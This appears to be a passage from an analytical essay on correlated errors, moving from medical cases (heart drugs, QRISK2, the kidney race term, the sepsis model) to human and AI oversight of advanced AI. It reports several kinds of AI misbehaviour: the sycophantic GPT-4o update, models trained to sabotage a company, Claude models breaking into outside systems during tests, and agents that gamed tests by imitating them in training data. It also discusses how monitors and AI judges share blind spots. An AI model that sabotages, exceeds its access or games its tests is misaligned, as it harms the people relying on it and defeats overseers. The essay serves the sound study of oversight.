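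An individual doctor had almost no chance of noticing that the drugs increased deaths. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months instead of 0.7, all in people with damaged hearts. A second opinion wouldn't have helped, because the second doctor would have looked at the same tracing, seen fewer extra beats and agreed that the drug was working.

Evidence of the danger had appeared in 1980, when Cowley, Skene and colleagues in Britain gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to about half of a group of fewer than a hundred heart-attack patients. Nine of the ten patients who died were in that half. The researchers attributed the difference to chance and did not publish the trial until 1993, when they presented it as an example of publication bias. CAST's researchers stopped giving the two drugs in April 1989, and prescriptions fell sharply afterward.

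So a profession can make the same lethal mistake in thousands of cases with nothing in common but a plausible theory.

### A heart-risk calculator that misread patients' records

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. English family doctors use it to decide whether to offer a cholesterol-lowering statin. SystmOne, a record system made by the company TPP, had a QRISK2 calculator that took its inputs from the patient's record. In April 2016, TPP found that the software had been matching some codes in the record to the wrong inputs. Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, that scores given since 2009 might have been wrong.

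The QRisk2 formula was correct. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details got the right score, as did anyone who used the online version. But about 2,500 practices were believed to be affected, according to BBC text archived by News Sniffer, and up to 270,000 patients, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). These figures are consistent with NHS England's expectation that the average practice would review up to about 100 patients.

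Thousands of doctors could have checked a score by hand at any time in those seven years, but the error was easy to miss. The average gap between the old and recalculated scores was fairly small, and the errors went in both directions. A score of 9% looks as plausible as one of 11%, though only the second is high enough for a statin under the current guidance. Doctors couldn't have detected the mistake from any one patient's outcome either, because some people with a 9% risk have heart attacks and most people with an 11% risk don't.

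TPP fixed the software quickly once it knew of the fault. The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, heard about the problem on April 26 and wrote to practices on May 11, according to Management in Practice. Pulse reported in *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* that TPP disabled the calculator on the regulator's orders. By June 9, just over six weeks after first hearing of the fault, the MHRA (2016) reported that TPP had fixed it. The official statements don't explain how TPP came across the error.

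Putting things right for patients was harder. TPP could recalculate everyone's score and sort the affected patients into four groups by urgency, and a health-service agency traced people who had moved to practices with other software. But the new scores used current data, so nobody could tell how much of a change came from the error and how much from several years of aging. Some patients taking statins now scored below 10%, possibly because the statins had lowered their cholesterol. NHS England advised telling these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score, and letting them choose whether to keep taking the drugs.

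### A race term in plain sight

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. In 1999, a study of diet and kidney disease produced a widely used equation for this, according to a request for feedback from the American transplant network (OPTN, 2021). The researchers had tried 16 variables, including race, Cynthia Delgado explains in *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (Healio, 2021). At the same creatinine level, the measured kidney function of participants who identified as Black was better on average, so the equation raised the estimate for every Black patient by about 20%. A 2009 successor raised it by about 16%.

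The estimate matters most for transplants. American patients can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20, on a scale where healthy young adults score around 100. The race term in the 2009 equation raised a Black patient's score from 20 to 23, so the patient could not start building up time until the score without the term fell to about 17. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* acknowledges that the overestimates could delay the start of a patient's waiting time.

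The race term was in the published equation, and many laboratories printed two results on the same report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. It still took 22 years, until 2021, for a task force of the two main American kidney organizations to recommend a replacement. The transplant network banned race-based formulas in June 2022. In 2023 it required every transplant center to review its waiting list and claim back the waiting time Black candidates had lost, which a doctor quoted by ConsultantLive called "a restorative policy".

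It took so long partly because people disagreed about whether the term was an error. The old equation overestimated Black patients' function by a median of 3.7 points and other patients' by 0.5. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, who developed the replacement in 2021, found that it underestimates Black patients' function by 3.6 points and overestimates other patients' by 3.9. The new equation spread the error more evenly and stopped it from delaying Black patients' transplants, but it was not simply more accurate. Adopting it was as much a decision about fairness as a correction, and a quicker audit would not have settled the question.

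### Two algorithms with the wrong target

Many American health systems use an algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs get extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm scored patients by their predicted medical costs. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

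The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, so a vendor's usual accuracy checks would have found nothing wrong. The researchers could detect the bias because they had both the algorithm's scores and the hospital's records of how ill patients were. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors helped decide who entered the program, but they undid only a small part of the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured disparity by 84%.

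Epic, the record-system company, released an algorithm in 2018 that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals turned it on. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the algorithm on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the algorithm assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert level tested, it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

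Billing was again part of the problem, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, called this definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also counted an antibiotic prescription as a sign of sepsis, so a doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score. A colleague who saw the alert might then mistake it for independent confirmation.

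The study is weaker evidence of shared errors than people often think. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, but the study doesn't show that doctors missed them because the model hadn't flagged them. Many doctors had evidently been treating patients without its help. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated in time, so the alerts changed little for most patients.

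The model also performed much worse at some hospitals than at others. The first version used the same fixed formula in every hospital, but its ranking score in outside tests ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that read about a good result elsewhere could have been badly misled about how well the model worked for its own patients.

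Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the original on the same patients. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025. But more than 100 organizations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released the replacement.

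Local tuning makes hospitals' errors less alike, but it also makes one hospital's audit less useful to the others. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. The hospitals still share some gaps, because the new version can't reliably score a patient in the first hour without a blood count. This was the situation in 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

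### An update that reached every user in a day

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

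OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The model did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results instead.

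By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. No other correction described here was nearly as fast. It probably helped that the change was obvious and that millions of people remembered how the model had behaved the week before. If GPT-4o had become slightly worse at recognizing one rare disease, very few users would have been able to notice.

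No one has counted how many professionals the update misled, if any. A sycophantic model mostly reinforces each person's own mistakes, like the version of GPT-4 that copied physicians' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues. But if most doctors already held the same wrong belief, the model would reinforce their shared mistake.

### Do invented court cases repeat?

The best-known AI failures have come from lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, one public database listed 2,203 court matters involving material that an AI had made up, 1,264 of them from that year. Professionals account for a minority of these, at least in the United States, where about 60% of the cases involved people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

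Lawyers' errors would be correlated in the strict sense if unrelated lawyers kept citing the same nonexistent case. If a hundred lawyers each cite a different nonexistent case, they make the same type of mistake, but their errors aren't correlated in this sense. Each opponent can look up the case and find nothing, and no false belief about the law spreads.

The limited evidence suggests that different lawyers rarely cite the same AI-invented case. The most famous such case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, comes from the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, as an example of the danger of invented citations in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer. These counts include only citations by courts, so they could have missed a lawyer's filing that cited *Varghese* without a judge remarking on it. Cronkite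 News (2025) reports on a lawyer whose fake authorities appeared in eight cases, but the cases were related and one person had filed them all.

A study of academic references gives indirect support. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references and checked 69,557 of them against publication databases. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced. Titles that the same model repeated when asked again were also more likely to be real. Most invented references seem to be random, one-off errors, so a second query is quite good at exposing them.

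In programming, though, models can repeat the same invention. Programmers build on packages, which are named pieces of ready-made code, and *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) studied how often models recommend packages that don't exist. When the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten reruns, according to Help Net Security's *Package hallucination*. These are correlated errors in the strict sense, and an attacker can exploit them by publishing malicious code under the invented name. Invented packages may repeat more than invented case citations because a package name is only a word or two, which leaves fewer plausible options than the combinations of parties, court, volume and page in a citation.

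Lawyers are more likely to share subtler errors, such as a wrong account of what a real case decided. Two lawyers who put the same question to the same research product may get the same misreading of a judgment, and anyone who checks only that the case exists will miss the error. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected more than 8,000 case citations from eight versions of ChatGPT, but they counted only the obvious errors, where the case didn't exist or had the wrong name. They could use the same collection to count how often an invented case appears twice. Counting repeated misreadings would be more useful, but it would take much more work.

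There was also a near miss after the judge in *Mata* attached the text of *Varghese* to the ruling as a warning. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both added the text and linked it to other cases that didn't exist. Within days they replaced it with an image and a disclaimer, but until then this one-off invention was in the sources that most American lawyers use to check whether a case is real.

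### Size, detection and repair

| Case | How long it lasted | What exposed it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs | A decade or more, counting from the theory | A randomized trial | Doctors stopped prescribing them |
| QRISK2 calculator | 7 years | Unpublished work by the vendor | The vendor fixed it in about six weeks |
| Kidney equation | 22 years | Nothing was hidden | National bodies replaced it, then restored waiting time |
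| Cost-based algorithm | Not known | Records of illness, compared with the scores | The vendor and researchers tested a new target |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 3 years until the Michigan study | One hospital's records and a clinical definition of sepsis | The vendor released a new version, but many customers kept the old one |
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | Users and staff who knew the earlier version | The vendor restored the earlier version in about a day |

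Central tools spread shared errors faster, but the table doesn't show that they make the errors larger. The heart drugs did the clearest and most serious harm, and they spread through journals, sales visits and colleagues' advice. The QRISK2 error was small for most of the patients it affected. OpenAI took two days to change the advice ChatGPT gave every user, whereas a custom takes years to spread through a profession. During those years, some doctors don't adopt it and others are unsure enough to enroll their patients in a trial.

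Central tools left better evidence than individual doctors' judgments did. TPP could recalculate old patients' scores, and Obermeyer and colleagues could compare an algorithm's stored scores with what happened to the patients, but nobody can rerun the judgment of a doctor who prescribed flecainide in 1987. One shared algorithm may therefore be easier to audit than a thousand doctors, as Hedden and Raghavan argue. Yet nobody used the evidence for years, even though in QRISK2's case any doctor could have found a discrepancy in a few minutes.

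In three of the cases, people were measuring the wrong thing. The doctors counted heartbeats when they wanted to prevent deaths, the care-program algorithm predicted spending when hospitals wanted to find sick patients, and Epic's first model learned from billing codes. Such a system works well enough when checked against its own target, so the error showed up only when researchers used a separate measure, such as deaths in a placebo group or a count of chronic illnesses. Second opinions did little for the same reason. According to the published accounts, no one discovered these errors because one doctor disagreed with another about a patient.

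Repair was fastest where one company controlled the tool and nobody disputed that it was broken. TPP and OpenAI could replace the faulty part. Epic controlled its model too, but left hospitals to decide when to move to the new version. The kidney equation had no owner who could switch it off, and its defenders had a reasonable case. Nobody had central control over prescriptions of the heart drugs either, but doctors changed quickly once a good trial gave a clear result, so strong evidence can apparently make up for some of the lack of central control.

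### The failures nobody has found

These cases are known because somebody noticed them, so they are a biased sample of shared errors. Suppose 100 flaws enter a profession's tools. Half are conspicuous, with a 50% chance each of being noticed in any year, and half are subtle, with a 2% chance. After five years, people would know of about 48 conspicuous flaws and 5 subtle ones. Anyone who studied the known cases would conclude that shared errors are mostly conspicuous and come to light within a year or two, even though 45 of the 47 flaws still in place would be subtle.

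The real cases may well be skewed like this. The flaw discovered fastest, GPT-4o's sycophancy, was one that ordinary users could notice in a conversation. Discovering the others required comparing the tool's answers with an independent measure of the truth. Where no such measure exists, or nobody has thought to make the comparison, the flaw remains unknown.

A list of known failures may also make tools look worse than the habits they replaced. Vendors presumably fix many small faults that never make the news, so the published cases are probably worse than the typical one. Errors in software are also easier to document than errors of custom, because a custom leaves no scores to reanalyze and it can take a large trial to show that it does harm. It took CAST to show that the heart drugs were doing harm, and most medical customs never get a trial of that size.

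The legal databases have the same limits. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the source of the 2,203 count, includes only errors that courts have identified. The UNC librarian who went through the American cases found it "somewhat chilling" to see only the filings in which someone got caught.

One way to find the rest is to check cases that nobody has complained about. Liu and colleagues built a citation checker from a language model with access to legal databases. It found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use. In the researchers' main test, it caught 84% of the errors they had planted, but judging by its scores, more than half of its alarms were false. It reliably caught citations to cases that don't exist, and struggled most with wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings.

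## What shared errors mean for human oversight of advanced AI

Developers can't test an AI model for every flaw before they release it, so they and regulators rely on human oversight to catch some of what the tests missed. The concern about professions sharing errors applies to these overseers too, in four steps:

1. Many overseers protect better than one only if some of them would notice what others miss. If each of 1,000 doctors has an independent 1% chance of noticing and reporting a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.004%.
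2. Overseers who form their judgment with help from the model under review, or from one like it, tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, the 1,000 doctors are as likely to miss the flaw as one doctor is, which is 99%.
3. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a flaw in the weights is in every copy. The same wrong answer can turn up in hospitals that have no contact with each other, where it looks like a consensus.
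4. If the wrong answers are also plausible, the flaw could get through both testing and review, and people would take the lack of complaints as a good sign.

Agreement among reviewers is much weaker evidence when they all defer to the same model. Suppose ten reviewers each approve 90% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones. If their errors are independent, ten approvals are about 3.4 million times as likely for a sound output as for a flawed one. If all ten repeat the verdict of one model with the same approval rates, the ratio is only 4.5, the same as for a single reviewer.

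Copies of a model almost certainly share its flaws. How much independence overseers lose has to be measured, and in the experiments on professionals the loss varied widely with how much people deferred.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described an early version of the worry about correlated AI failures in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagined a world that has handed much of its economy and government to AI systems. Some of these systems seek influence, and training doesn't remove them because behaving well helps them gain it. Eventually society reaches "the point where we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then makes a few systems fail. Their failures push other systems further from the conditions they were trained for,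 and those fail too.

Christiano describes failures with a different cause than a profession's trust in a flawed product. Doctors can share a chatbot's blind spot even if the chatbot has no goals, and their errors accumulate quietly instead of cascading. But two of Christiano's points apply to both cases. The first is that people will have to automate the checks on AI once it can outthink them, which exposes the checks to the same problem. The second is that a society that is good at fixing small failures may have no medium-sized ones to warn it before a large one.

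### AI models as judges of other models

People can't read everything that AI models produce, so developers already use models to grade other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when the judge and the judged make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

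Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. CAPA subtracts this because two independent models, each right 90% of the time, will agree on at least 81% of questions. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so a model that splits 51–49 between two options counts as close to one that splits 49–51.

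Nine models graded other models' written answers to exam questions without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' actual accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

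An AI model that judges answers without an answer key has to rely on what it has already learned, so it will probably approve an answer that repeats its own mistake. Using another company's model as the judge helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI judges will become less useful just as people come to depend on them more. The researchers doubt that question difficulty explains the trend, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

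The trend is less certain than the finding about judges. CAPA's expected agreement assumes that independent models pick at random among the wrong answers, and the measure Kim and colleagues used has the same weakness. Both studies also used leaderboard data from Hugging Face, so the second only partly confirms the first.

### People who notice what models miss

Human reviewers are valuable if their mistakes differ from a model's, even when they make more of them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that oversight should aim to combine people and AI so that together they do better than either alone. They tested this by having reviewers judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models was accurate.

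An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. The researchers then let people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%, so using the human verdicts there raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the web evidence the AI had found.

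When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. When they saw only the search results and quoted evidence, they did better than unaided raters where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. Once the pool of raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

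This is good evidence that people can add something to a more accurate AI. But the method sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about. Based on the published figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences that no person would have reviewed because the AI was confident. A subtle flaw in a model could easily produce confident errors like these.

Later tests on more varied tasks were less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that combining people's answers with a model's raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

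In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had committees of three online workers answer 3,957 questions related to oversight, with and without AI help. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe and whether a model is lying. In one version, the workers saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. The table compares the committees with Sonnet's own separate answers. The researchers published some of the figures, and the rest are calculated from those.

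| | No AI help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Committee right when Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Committee right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Both wrong (double-fault rate) | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 13.0% | 13.3% |

The committees' overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. A developer that tracked only accuracy would have seen almost no sign that the reviewers had become considerably less useful as a check. In one set of tasks, committees also recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with one of the two kinds of help tested and 84.9% with the other.

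The researchers caution that the AI's help may not have caused the differences between the groups. The workers also weren't specialists, and the questions were ones that models often get wrong. The result conflicts with the lung-scan experiment, where the AI corrected a bias that the trainees already shared.

Unaided people still complemented a model better than a second model did. The correlation between their errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. By the formula for the effective number of judges, a model and a human committee count as 1.4 judges, while the two models count as 1.25. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the unaided committee would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. None of the selection rules that Shi and colleagues tried came close to this consistently, and on average the best ones did slightly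 worse than using the more accurate source every time.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include some used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to an annotated edition of *Article 14*, the requirements apply from December 2, 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

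The article doesn't generally require overseers to be independent of each other. A hospital could presumably comply by having several well-trained doctors who can each override the system, even if they all check its answers with the same chatbot. Awareness of automation bias is useful, but the physicians in Pakistan who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's answers had received 20 hours of AI training.

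The exception concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, though governments can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to the recital explaining the rule, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organization, and one may be the system's operator. Both also know which match the system proposed, so the same output can mislead them both, even though the separate checks keep one from copying the other.

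Regulators could still consider overseers' independence when judging whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would only show that the overseers exist, but in an experiment, testers could plant known errors and count how many get past every overseer.

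### From medicine to advanced AI

Most of the evidence about shared errors comes from medicine, where mistakes often show up later. Even there, some of the errors described in the previous section lasted for years, and a flaw that appears only in rare conditions would be harder to find.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 1 of every 100,000 consultations. A test with 10,000 typical consultations has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If doctors consult the model a million times a day, as they did with OpenEvidence on one day in March 2026, the flaw will appear about ten times a day. But a doctor who consults it 1,000 times a year will encounter the flaw only about once a century, so it will look like a freak mistake to any doctor who notices it.

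Developers may not be able to keep such flaws out of a model by screening its training data. Research in 2026, including Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues' *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that harmful data can pass screening.

For the most capable systems, waiting for outcomes may be too dangerous. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

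AI agents with the same weights and training may make the same mistake in many separate studies. Anyone who treats those studies as independent will be too confident in their combined results, even if each study's own uncertainty is reported accurately. In most sciences, later results eventually expose such mistakes. In research on whether advanced AI is safe, the result that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

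Overseeing advanced AI involves a problem that medicine mostly lacks. Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Tumors are not selected for their ability to fool radiologists, so overseeing AI may be harder than the medical evidence suggests.

In other ways, the comparison with medicine overstates the risk that reviewers will miss an AI's flaws. Doctors use AI to treat patients and discover flaws only as a by-product, while a developer can employ people whose whole job is to find them. Researchers can also run a model on thousands of variations of the same input. The medical evidence makes it plausible that human reviewers of advanced AI could share the model's errors, but it can't show how likely a catastrophic flaw is.

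### Other layers of protection

Professionals are only one layer of protection, so another safeguard may still catch a flaw they all miss. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail in the same conditions.

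Researchers who compared seven methods of making AI safe, mostly ways of training or designing it, tentatively concluded that many could fail in the same conditions. They left out safety evaluations and monitoring, but considered both promising additions because they work so differently from the seven methods. By the same reasoning, a doctor who examines the patient without the model's help is a valuable extra safeguard.

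Developers also test models directly, without waiting for professionals to notice a problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined models at Anthropic. Together they identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and they raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. Direct testing can therefore work, but the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. A flaw that appears only in rare conditions is harder to find, even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

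Misalignment is behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The company considers severe, unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

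Outside evaluators can check such claims, but their independence has limits too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only the developer's evidence can more easily find mistakes in its reasoning than problems it never looked for. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

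Giving outside evaluators greater access can help in unplanned ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. While gathering material to share with METR, staff discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth.

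The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. No profession could reread its records on that scale. A search like this could find a flaw that each doctor meets once a century, but only if the searchers know what to look for. A first scan looked for concrete signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. When Claude reviews Claude's conduct, there is a risk of shared blind spots, though the first scan limited that risk because it didn't depend on Claude's judgment.

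### Fixing a flaw in one place

Once someone finds a flaw in a shared model, its developer can correct every copy, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day.

Developers may get better at such repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents used further training to improve models' scores on tests of problems such as deception and sycophancy, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The agents didn't need ideas from human researchers.

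But these problems were already known and could be measured with tests, which isn't true of a flaw that nobody has noticed. The agents also sometimes tried to cheat, for example by building training data that imitated the test. A higher score may then mean only that the model has learned the test, so people still need another way to check that the flaw is gone.
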